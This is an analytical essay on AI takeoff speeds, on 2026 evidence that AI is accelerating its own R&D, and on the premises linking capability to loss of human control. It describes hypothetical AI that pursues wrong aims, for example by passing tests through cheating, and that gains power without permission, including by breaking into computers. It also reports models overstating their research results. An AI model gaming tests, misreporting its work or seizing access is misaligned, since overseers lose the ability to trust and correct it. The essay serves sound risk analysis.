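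This is why he associates slow takeoff with earlier effects. Suppose human-level AI requires twenty years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help with the research, it arrives in twenty years. If weaker AI doubles the pace after ten years, it arrives in fifteen, and the world has felt the effects for the last five. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also argues that gradual progress reaches human-level AI sooner, if AI research is equally difficult in both cases.

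When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the proposal, Yudkowsky objected that the difficulty differs between the two cases. People who expect a sudden takeoff often believe that superintelligence needs only a few insights and is therefore nearer. If the sudden path needs only eight years of research, it beats the gradual path in the example by seven years. He is right that slow takeoff brings large effects earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but not necessarily relative to today.

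Yudkowsky also expected the test to miss the outcome he fears. His main forecast was that the economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep the effects of weaker AI out of the output figures. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes most of the time.

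Even a takeoff that counts as slow under the test can feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. The table shows this scenario with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
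| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, or more than doubles if human output grows 3 per cent a year. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though the economy looks ordinary in year 1 and is doubling annually four years later.

### Smooth or sudden

Speed and continuity are separate questions. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, but progress can be extremely fast without one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

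*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* looks for the causes of jumps in the history of technology. Early guns were in many ways worse than crossbows, and they improved smoothly over centuries into muskets and rifles. Powered flight came suddenly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction does not start until all the necessary parts are in place. AI now attracts far too much effort to resemble early flight, so the case for a jump depends on whether intelligence has a threshold like that of a chain reaction.

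Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI improving itself might take off suddenly, and he compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006, the reaction grows. He thought the AI's improvement should likewise either die out or accelerate rapidly, because only an unusually exact law of diminishing returns would produce a gentle takeoff.

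The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction leaves out generation time, which weakens it. At a growth factor of 1.0006 per round, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Neutrons get through these very quickly, but AI systems that needed three months per round would take about 289 years. Crossing the threshold produces a sudden takeoff only if the gains per round are large or the rounds are very short.

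His other evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size and share most of their design with chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees do not have even a tenth of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution selected for, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain produced a mind that could master far more subjects.

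That answer shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will find one before they have made large gains by other means. Yudkowsky himself noted that systems such as GPT-3 had instead gained broad but shallow abilities. Companies have since sold language models at many levels of ability, as Christiano's view would suggest. There could still be a threshold at a higher level. A jump also doesn't require recursive self-improvement. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary work by human developers may produce big enough leaps before it begins.

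### One project or the whole economy

The best-known dispute about takeoff, between Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, was mostly about where it would happen. They debated it in blog posts in 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a rise in capability that was fast, taking weeks or hours, and local, with a single AI leaving everything else in the world far behind.

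Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its effects would be enormous. Hanson also expected growth to speed up greatly. But he thought there was less than a 1 per cent chance that one hand-coded system would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

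Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. The nearest real case was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its own inventions to make better ones. The team didn't take over any industry, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

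Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, while an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. It could also get a lot of computing power at once, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended computers. Other projects would not share its gains, because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that one system could hardly use what another had learned.

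*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened about fifteen years later and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before human brain emulation, and that Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was a dead end. But Hanson was closer on how much AI projects would have in common. Most developers have settled on one design, the transformer, and an improvement found in one project often works in others. Hanson was also closer on hardware. Yudkowsky had suspected that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough for a mind of roughly human ability, but the progress of the 2010s depended on huge increases in computing power.

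These results remove Yudkowsky's main technical reason for expecting gains to stay in one place, which was that AI systems would have incompatible designs. Takeoff could still be local, because a company can keep a discovery secret or own more chips than its rivals.

### Three feedback loops

Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly treated self-improvement as one process. Davidson and colleagues divide it into three loops, which have very different delays.

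| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, training methods and data | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
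| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5-fold |

The room for growth is a rough estimate of how far each loop could go before nearing physical limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the software loop has room for about four such advances.

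Progress accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. This is the growth model's condition that λ exceed β. For software, each doubling of input is estimated to yield 1.2 doublings of output, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which is why the odds are even. Robots that can build robots and factories nearly meet the condition automatically, because twice as many of them can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design is then enough to meet it. All these odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

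The loops could drive three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, better software alone is enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs all three loops. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 per cent for a software explosion, 75 per cent for an AI-technology explosion and 90 per cent for a full-stack explosion. They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data. They expect chip production to come last, because it needs advanced robots.

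A weak software loop therefore does not rule out an explosion. In the scenario they call gradual, neither software nor chip design is enough, and progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace but eventually becomes extremely fast as robots build more factories. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then improves more slowly until the chip loops catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no visible pause.

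The delays also make a fast takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, less likely, and Davidson and colleagues consider one very unlikely. If training a model takes three months, AI is unlikely to get from human level to superintelligence in days. However, the delays could shrink, and some improvements to a finished model take much less time than training a new one.

### Three invented trajectories

In three hypothetical worlds, AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030. Human-level AI means AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

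In the "Boom" scenario, AI spreads through the economy, and world output grows by 20 per cent a year. AI reaches human level at the start of 2038. One company's system then becomes superintelligent in three days, a gain that would have taken twenty years at the earlier pace of AI progress. World output doubles within the year.

**Laboratory.** One company uses AI mainly for its own research. Its systems reach human level at the start of 2032 and superintelligence a year later. Each month's gain is slightly larger than the last. World output grows by 3 per cent a year until the start of 2034 and then doubles in a year.

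**Long climb.** The share of tasks that AI can do rises by two percentage points a year, except in one week at the start of 2035, when a new algorithm lifts it from 30 to 60 per cent. Rivals copy the algorithm within months. AI reaches human level in 2055 and superintelligence in 2095. World output never grows by more than 6 per cent a year.

| Definition | Boom | Laboratory | Long climb |
|---|---|---|---|
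| Timeline from 2030 to superintelligence | 8 years | 3 years | 65 years |
| Davidson's clock, from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks | 8 years | 2 years | 25 years |
| Bostrom's class | Fast (3 days) | Moderate (1 year) | Slow (40 years) |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast | Neither |
| Progress in capability | Jump in 2038 | Smooth | Jump in 2035 |
| Location | Whole economy, then one company | One company | Whole industry |
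| Yudkowsky's foom | Yes | No, it takes too long | No |

Boom has the fastest takeoff of the three by Bostrom's measure, elapsed time, but it is slow by Christiano's test, because output doubled between 2030 and 2034, before it doubled in a single year. Laboratory is fast by Christiano's test, because output rose by only 13 per cent in the four years before it doubled in one. Long climb has neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling that the test compares. Whether a takeoff is smooth also depends on the measure. In Laboratory, capability rises smoothly while economic growth jumps from 3 to 100 per cent.

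### What the distinctions change in practice

World output would give governments poor warning. In Laboratory, the statistics look normal until a year after superintelligence exists. For earlier warning, officials would need to know how fast research is moving inside the leading companies, and a few companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure this.

The type of loop determines what outsiders can monitor and who can intervene. A software explosion runs on existing chips, so restricting only the sale of new ones may do little to stop it. Davidson and colleagues think it would probably happen in the United States and could concentrate power in one country or even one company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup. If progress depends on new chips, countries that help supply them, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, gain influence. A full-stack explosion needs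 mines, power stations and factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide. It would spread power more widely and might favour countries that can expand industry quickly, including China and the Gulf states.

How much preparation can wait until takeoff begins depends on how long takeoff lasts in calendar time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid change would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If the critical stage takes months, a legislature that starts work when that stage begins will probably finish too late, so somebody has to settle beforehand who may order a halt and on what evidence. If it takes decades, governments can correct their early mistakes. Bostrom's classes are useful here only if the time they measure includes the period in which people can still act. In Boom, the eight years before human-level AI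 would matter far more than the three days after it.

Continuity affects how far a laboratory can trust its tests. Results from one model are a reasonable guide to a slightly stronger one if capability rises smoothly. If jumps are possible, the laboratory needs stricter limits on a new model until it has tested that model directly. The level at which a jump occurs matters more than its size. The jump in Long climb is large, but it leaves AI well below human level, and researchers have decades to study the result.

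Whether takeoff is local affects how urgent work on AI risk is. Hanson doubts a local explosion will happen, but argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that the prospect of one is a reason to start that work early. He is less troubled by a gradual loss of control to more capable successors, since every human generation has had to accept something similar. Anyone not reassured by that comparison has reason to prepare for a slow, distributed takeoff as well.

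## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion would show up very late in economic statistics, so useful evidence has to come from inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. In 2026, Anthropic let outside evaluators examine its research, OpenAI published an internal measure of its models' progress, and Google DeepMind reported on its own pace. The three assessments differed in what they measured and in their conclusions.

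### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

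METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

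Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore partly check the speed-up, but they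 have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused it.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread that opened that year. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may simply be the gain that OpenAI got a year earlier from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to teach models to work through a problem before answering. On the public ECI, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies were introducing reasoning models, but only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's show a similar break in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

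METR's view of late 2025 leaves room for this. The disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high since then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted parts of the assessment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The scores might also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a one-time jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change of pace, could explain the results for public models, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A jump combined with faster progress is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite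 well.

None of these alternatives removes the speed-up. They make its size less certain, and AI's share of it less certain still.

### How much extra labour a doubled pace requires

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms that use the compute more efficiently. Growth in compute did not speed up, so algorithms had to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
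2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher pace, the required increase may be about tenfold.

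Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

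Sceptics can also use Cotra's calculation. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, returns to labour alone diminish steeply, and the next doubling will need far more labour.

Some forecasters still changed their minds sharply. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, takes METR's figures to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November 2026. All the group's forecasters now expect that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without AI ones. METR's report was the largest single influence on this forecast, so the forecast is not independent support for METR's finding. The group also produced some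 of its results by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. It reported the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero.

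Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it. The second line covers only a few months and a few models.

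In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that ordinary human work could explain the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model it finished around March 2026 brought together two years of research. In gw's account, once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the ideas it had accumulated and use computing power it had been unable to use well. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to improve on, without insisting that it is true.

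Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same general point and publishes Anthropic's loss curve.

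In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but two broader capability indices did not. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that one part of its AI development sped up, but it does little to show that AI was the cause. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. That would mean most of AI's contribution is still to come.

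### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives these figures.

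The report shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of research. Writing code is only part of the work, and a company can produce much more code without getting better models any sooner.

A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The pace may have changed since October, which would explain the apparent reversal, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help with its own development may keep progress steady rather than speed it up, and the index would have risen more slowly without that help. In any case, an index that a company has tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in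 an interview.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

The research group Epoch AI tested the creative part of the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

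This result comes from one task, and the companies have since built stronger models, but it is still evidence that the tested models could not take over AI research from people. It does not contradict METR, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code, running experiments and fixing errors while people supply most of the new ideas.

The models' write-ups also overstated their results. A company that relied on such write-ups to decide what to try next would waste some of the time AI had saved it, and if it used them to judge its progress, it would overestimate how fast it was moving.

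### Whether better software alone could sustain an explosion

If AI took over all AI research, progress would become faster. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether it would keep getting faster, considering only software and holding the stock of chips fixed.

In the standard research model, growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nobody can observe either number directly, but history gives an estimate of their ratio. In that model, the percentage growth of software efficiency A is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is research labour. If L and A have both grown at steady percentage rates, the effect of more researchers must exactly cancel the effect of scarcer ideas, so

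λ/β = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research labour)

For example, if efficiency doubled every six months while the number of researchers doubled every year, the ratio would be 2, and automated research would accelerate. If the number of researchers had to double every three months to achieve the same progress, the ratio would be 1/2, and progress would slow once the stock of chips stopped growing.

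Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double, meaning how long until the same performance needs half as much computing.

| Field | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, running a model (2012 to 2017) | 15 months |
| Image recognition, training (2012 to 2019) | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 or 6 months, in two analyses |
| The board game Go, training | 4 months |
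| The video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training (2012 to 2023) | 8 months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14) |
| Language models, cost of running (since November 2021) | 3.6 months |

They give most weight to language models. The training figure is probably too slow, because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and the cost figure is probably too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on about six months. They measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, so the ratio is probably above 1.

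The estimate is rough, and the range that Davidson and colleagues later gave for the ratio includes both an explosion and a fairly quick slowdown. The method may also overstate how much researchers contributed. Companies bought far more computing power for experiments in the same years, and a simple headcount attributes any progress from that extra computing to people. In an explosion on existing chips, researchers would not have such growth in computing power.

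Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles, the fixed computing power available for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. They expect both to slow progress but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating, since better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger.

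He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Some economists hold that extra labour hardly helps unless the supply of computing power also grows faster. If METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace from labour alone would refute the strongest version of that view. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never find them. Davidson now expects companies to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he writes that whether an explosion would follow "could go either way".

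### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is usually optimistic about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI is superhuman in some narrow fields and already helps to improve AI, but he denies that this feedback loop can sustain itself. He estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so.

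Such a shortfall limits how far AI can improve itself. If every gain in capability leads, through better research, to a further gain one-fifth as large, an initial gain of 10 points brings 2 more, then 0.4, then 0.08, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If each further gain is one-tenth as large, the total stays below 11.2. In both cases AI improves AI in every round, but progress soon almost stops unless people or new chips contribute further gains.

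Naam gives several reasons for thinking the loop is weak. Real research is harder than benchmarks, and in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of it. Each rise in capability speeds up research less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In a follow-up, he argues that large swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

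Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. Within two months, METR's report and OpenAI's loss record undermined that point, at least for those two companies. Naam had noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

His argument about short tasks is stronger against an explosion than against a speed-up. Much of a researcher's day consists of short tasks, so AI could help a company work much faster even if it could not run a project from start to finish. But the loop would need AI that can choose the projects and judge the results to sustain itself without people, which is roughly what Epoch's models failed to do.

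Cotra and Naam both argue that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold research at its new speed, but only Cotra expects it to grow fast enough.

Unlike Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI progress has accelerated. But research spending has risen faster than progress, so each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes their argument.

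Their cost data offer an alternative to the feedback explanation, since a company can speed up without a feedback loop by spending much more. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speedup, but not every other kind of spending. Rising costs don't settle whether there is a feedback loop, because ideas also get harder to find in Eth and Davidson's model, and the dispute is about whether β is larger than λ. A unit of progress is also hard to define, because a ten-point gain on a capability index may be worth far more to research at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

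For the opposing view, Smith quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics. AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. Patel expects the same in AI research because its results can also be checked and because anyone persistent enough to combine ideas from different fields can find many easy gains. The comparison is fair for small experiments but weaker for methods whose benefits appear only at full scale, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a full training run takes months and a great deal of scarce computing power.

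### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Severin Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

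Most of the 25 participants described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that handle parts of a project, then to systems that carry out whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would leave outsiders with even less data.

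The results describe these 25 people better than they describe the field as a whole. The team invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. It found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to be invited or to accept.

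The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in capability that eventually needs no human help. Exponential growth can be slow, so a participant could expect an explosion in this sense and still doubt that superintelligence would arrive within a few years.

Company researchers may differ from academics because they see unreleased models and internal data, and because they work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress. The interviews cannot show which matters more. The division is also not absolute. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academic AI researchers, joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

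### Which claims the evidence supports

| Evidence | Claims it bears on | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Acceleration, feedback | Progress roughly doubled in pace, probably with much help from AI |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Acceleration | Pretraining sped up, for unknown reasons |
| Google DeepMind's October report | Acceleration, feedback | No speed-up despite heavy use of AI |
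| Epoch AI's test | Feedback | The tested models could not replace inventive researchers |
| Eth and Davidson's estimate | Feedback, speed | Slightly better than even odds that software progress would accelerate by itself |
| Naam | Feedback, speed | AI helps, but too weakly to sustain the loop |
| Garicano and Imas | Acceleration, feedback | Progress has sped up but costs more per unit |
| Field and colleagues | None directly | Many researchers worry, but they disagree about explosive growth |

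There is a good case for a modest version of the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. AI now does useful work in AI research, and at one leading company it has probably helped produce better models sooner. AI progress has also accelerated somewhat, though not at every company. Neither finding shows that technology in general is advancing faster.

The evidence does not show how capable AI will become. Benchmark scores measure performance on tasks that people have been able to write and grade, and a faster rise in those scores does not show where progress will end.

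The measurements don't show a loss of control either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. There is only a hint of unpredictability. Events badly surprised the AI Futures Project less than three months after its previous forecast, but a wrong forecast is far from the inability to predict that Vinge described as an opaque wall.

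Past growth also cannot prove that a singularity lies ahead. It is hard to tell from one year's average even whether the pace of progress is still rising. If Anthropic's pace doubled at once in October 2025 and then stayed level, the following twelve months would contain 24 months of progress at the old rate. They would contain the same amount if the pace instead rose evenly over the year to three times its old level. Over the next year, the first path would bring another 24 months of progress, while the second would bring 48 if the pace kept rising at the same rate.

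## From greater capability to loss of human control

An AI system does not take control from anyone merely by improving twice as fast, or ten times as fast. An argument that starts with rapid growth in capability and ends with loss of control needs four premises:

1. AI systems become capable enough to defeat the people who would correct them, or so useful that society cannot function without them.
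2. The systems pursue aims that differ from ours.
3. The systems can turn their ability into power.
4. People do not correct the systems while they still can.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend every step of the argument from greater capability to loss of control. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress does not stop at human level, that superintelligence will very likely behave as if it has goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

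The premise about capability has the most evidence. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. However, skill at games and mathematics is imperfect evidence of skill at gaining power, because a Go program learns from millions of games with clear results, and no system can practise seizing power that many times.

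The premise about aims rests on the fact that training rewards what a system does, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A coding system that earns rewards for passing tests may aim to write working software or only to pass the tests. Its makers can tell which only in cases where the system could also pass by cheating, so a wrong aim can easily go unnoticed. The argument by Bensinger and colleagues also requires wrong aims to be very likely, which is harder to establish.

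An AI system can gain power if people give it access to money, computers or official decisions, or if it gets that access without permission. The first route requires much less ability from the system. Danaher's example of a brilliant machine that is sealed off and has no influence on the world shows why the step from capability to power needs its own defence.

Suppose someone gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent. If slower progress halved the chance that people fail to correct the systems, the total would fall to about 12 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slower progress can greatly reduce the risk without making AI less capable or improving its aims.

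### What speed changes

Suppose people need R months to respond to a warning sign, which includes noticing it, agreeing on what it means and acting. Let G be the amount of progress, in months at the old pace, between the warning sign and the point where the systems can resist correction. If progress is now s times as fast as before, people have G/s months, and they act in time only if

R < G/s

If R is 4 months and G is 24 months, people can cope with any pace below six times the old one. Doubling the pace leaves them 12 months, well over the 4 they need. Ord's tenfold speed-up leaves them only about ten weeks, so they respond too late, even though the systems, their aims and the people are unchanged.

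Speed has some effect on the other premises. Fast progress leaves researchers less time to learn how to give AI the right aims, and it may widen one company's lead, which makes power easier to gain. But speed alone cannot give a system bad aims or connect it to anything.

The time people need to respond can also change. AI tools might help them notice trouble sooner, which would make faster progress safe. But if nobody is willing to act, even slow progress is unsafe. Fast and slow progress can therefore each occur with or without loss of control.

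| Growth | Control | What happens | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Lost | AI takes over a company's research and trains successors that the staff cannot check. | People run out of time. |
| Fast | Kept | A company gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year, and every system accepts correction. | The systems' aims leave room for correction. |
| Slow | Lost | Over decades, firms and governments come to depend on AI systems and stop steering them. | People have time but do not use it. |
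| Slow | Kept | AI spreads through the economy about as gradually as electricity did, under human supervision. | People decide how much power AI gets. |

### The September 2026 white paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September by 22 researchers, is the most detailed recent argument that rapid AI progress is dangerous. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan. Davidson and Eth are also co-authors, so the paper does not independently confirm their earlier estimates.

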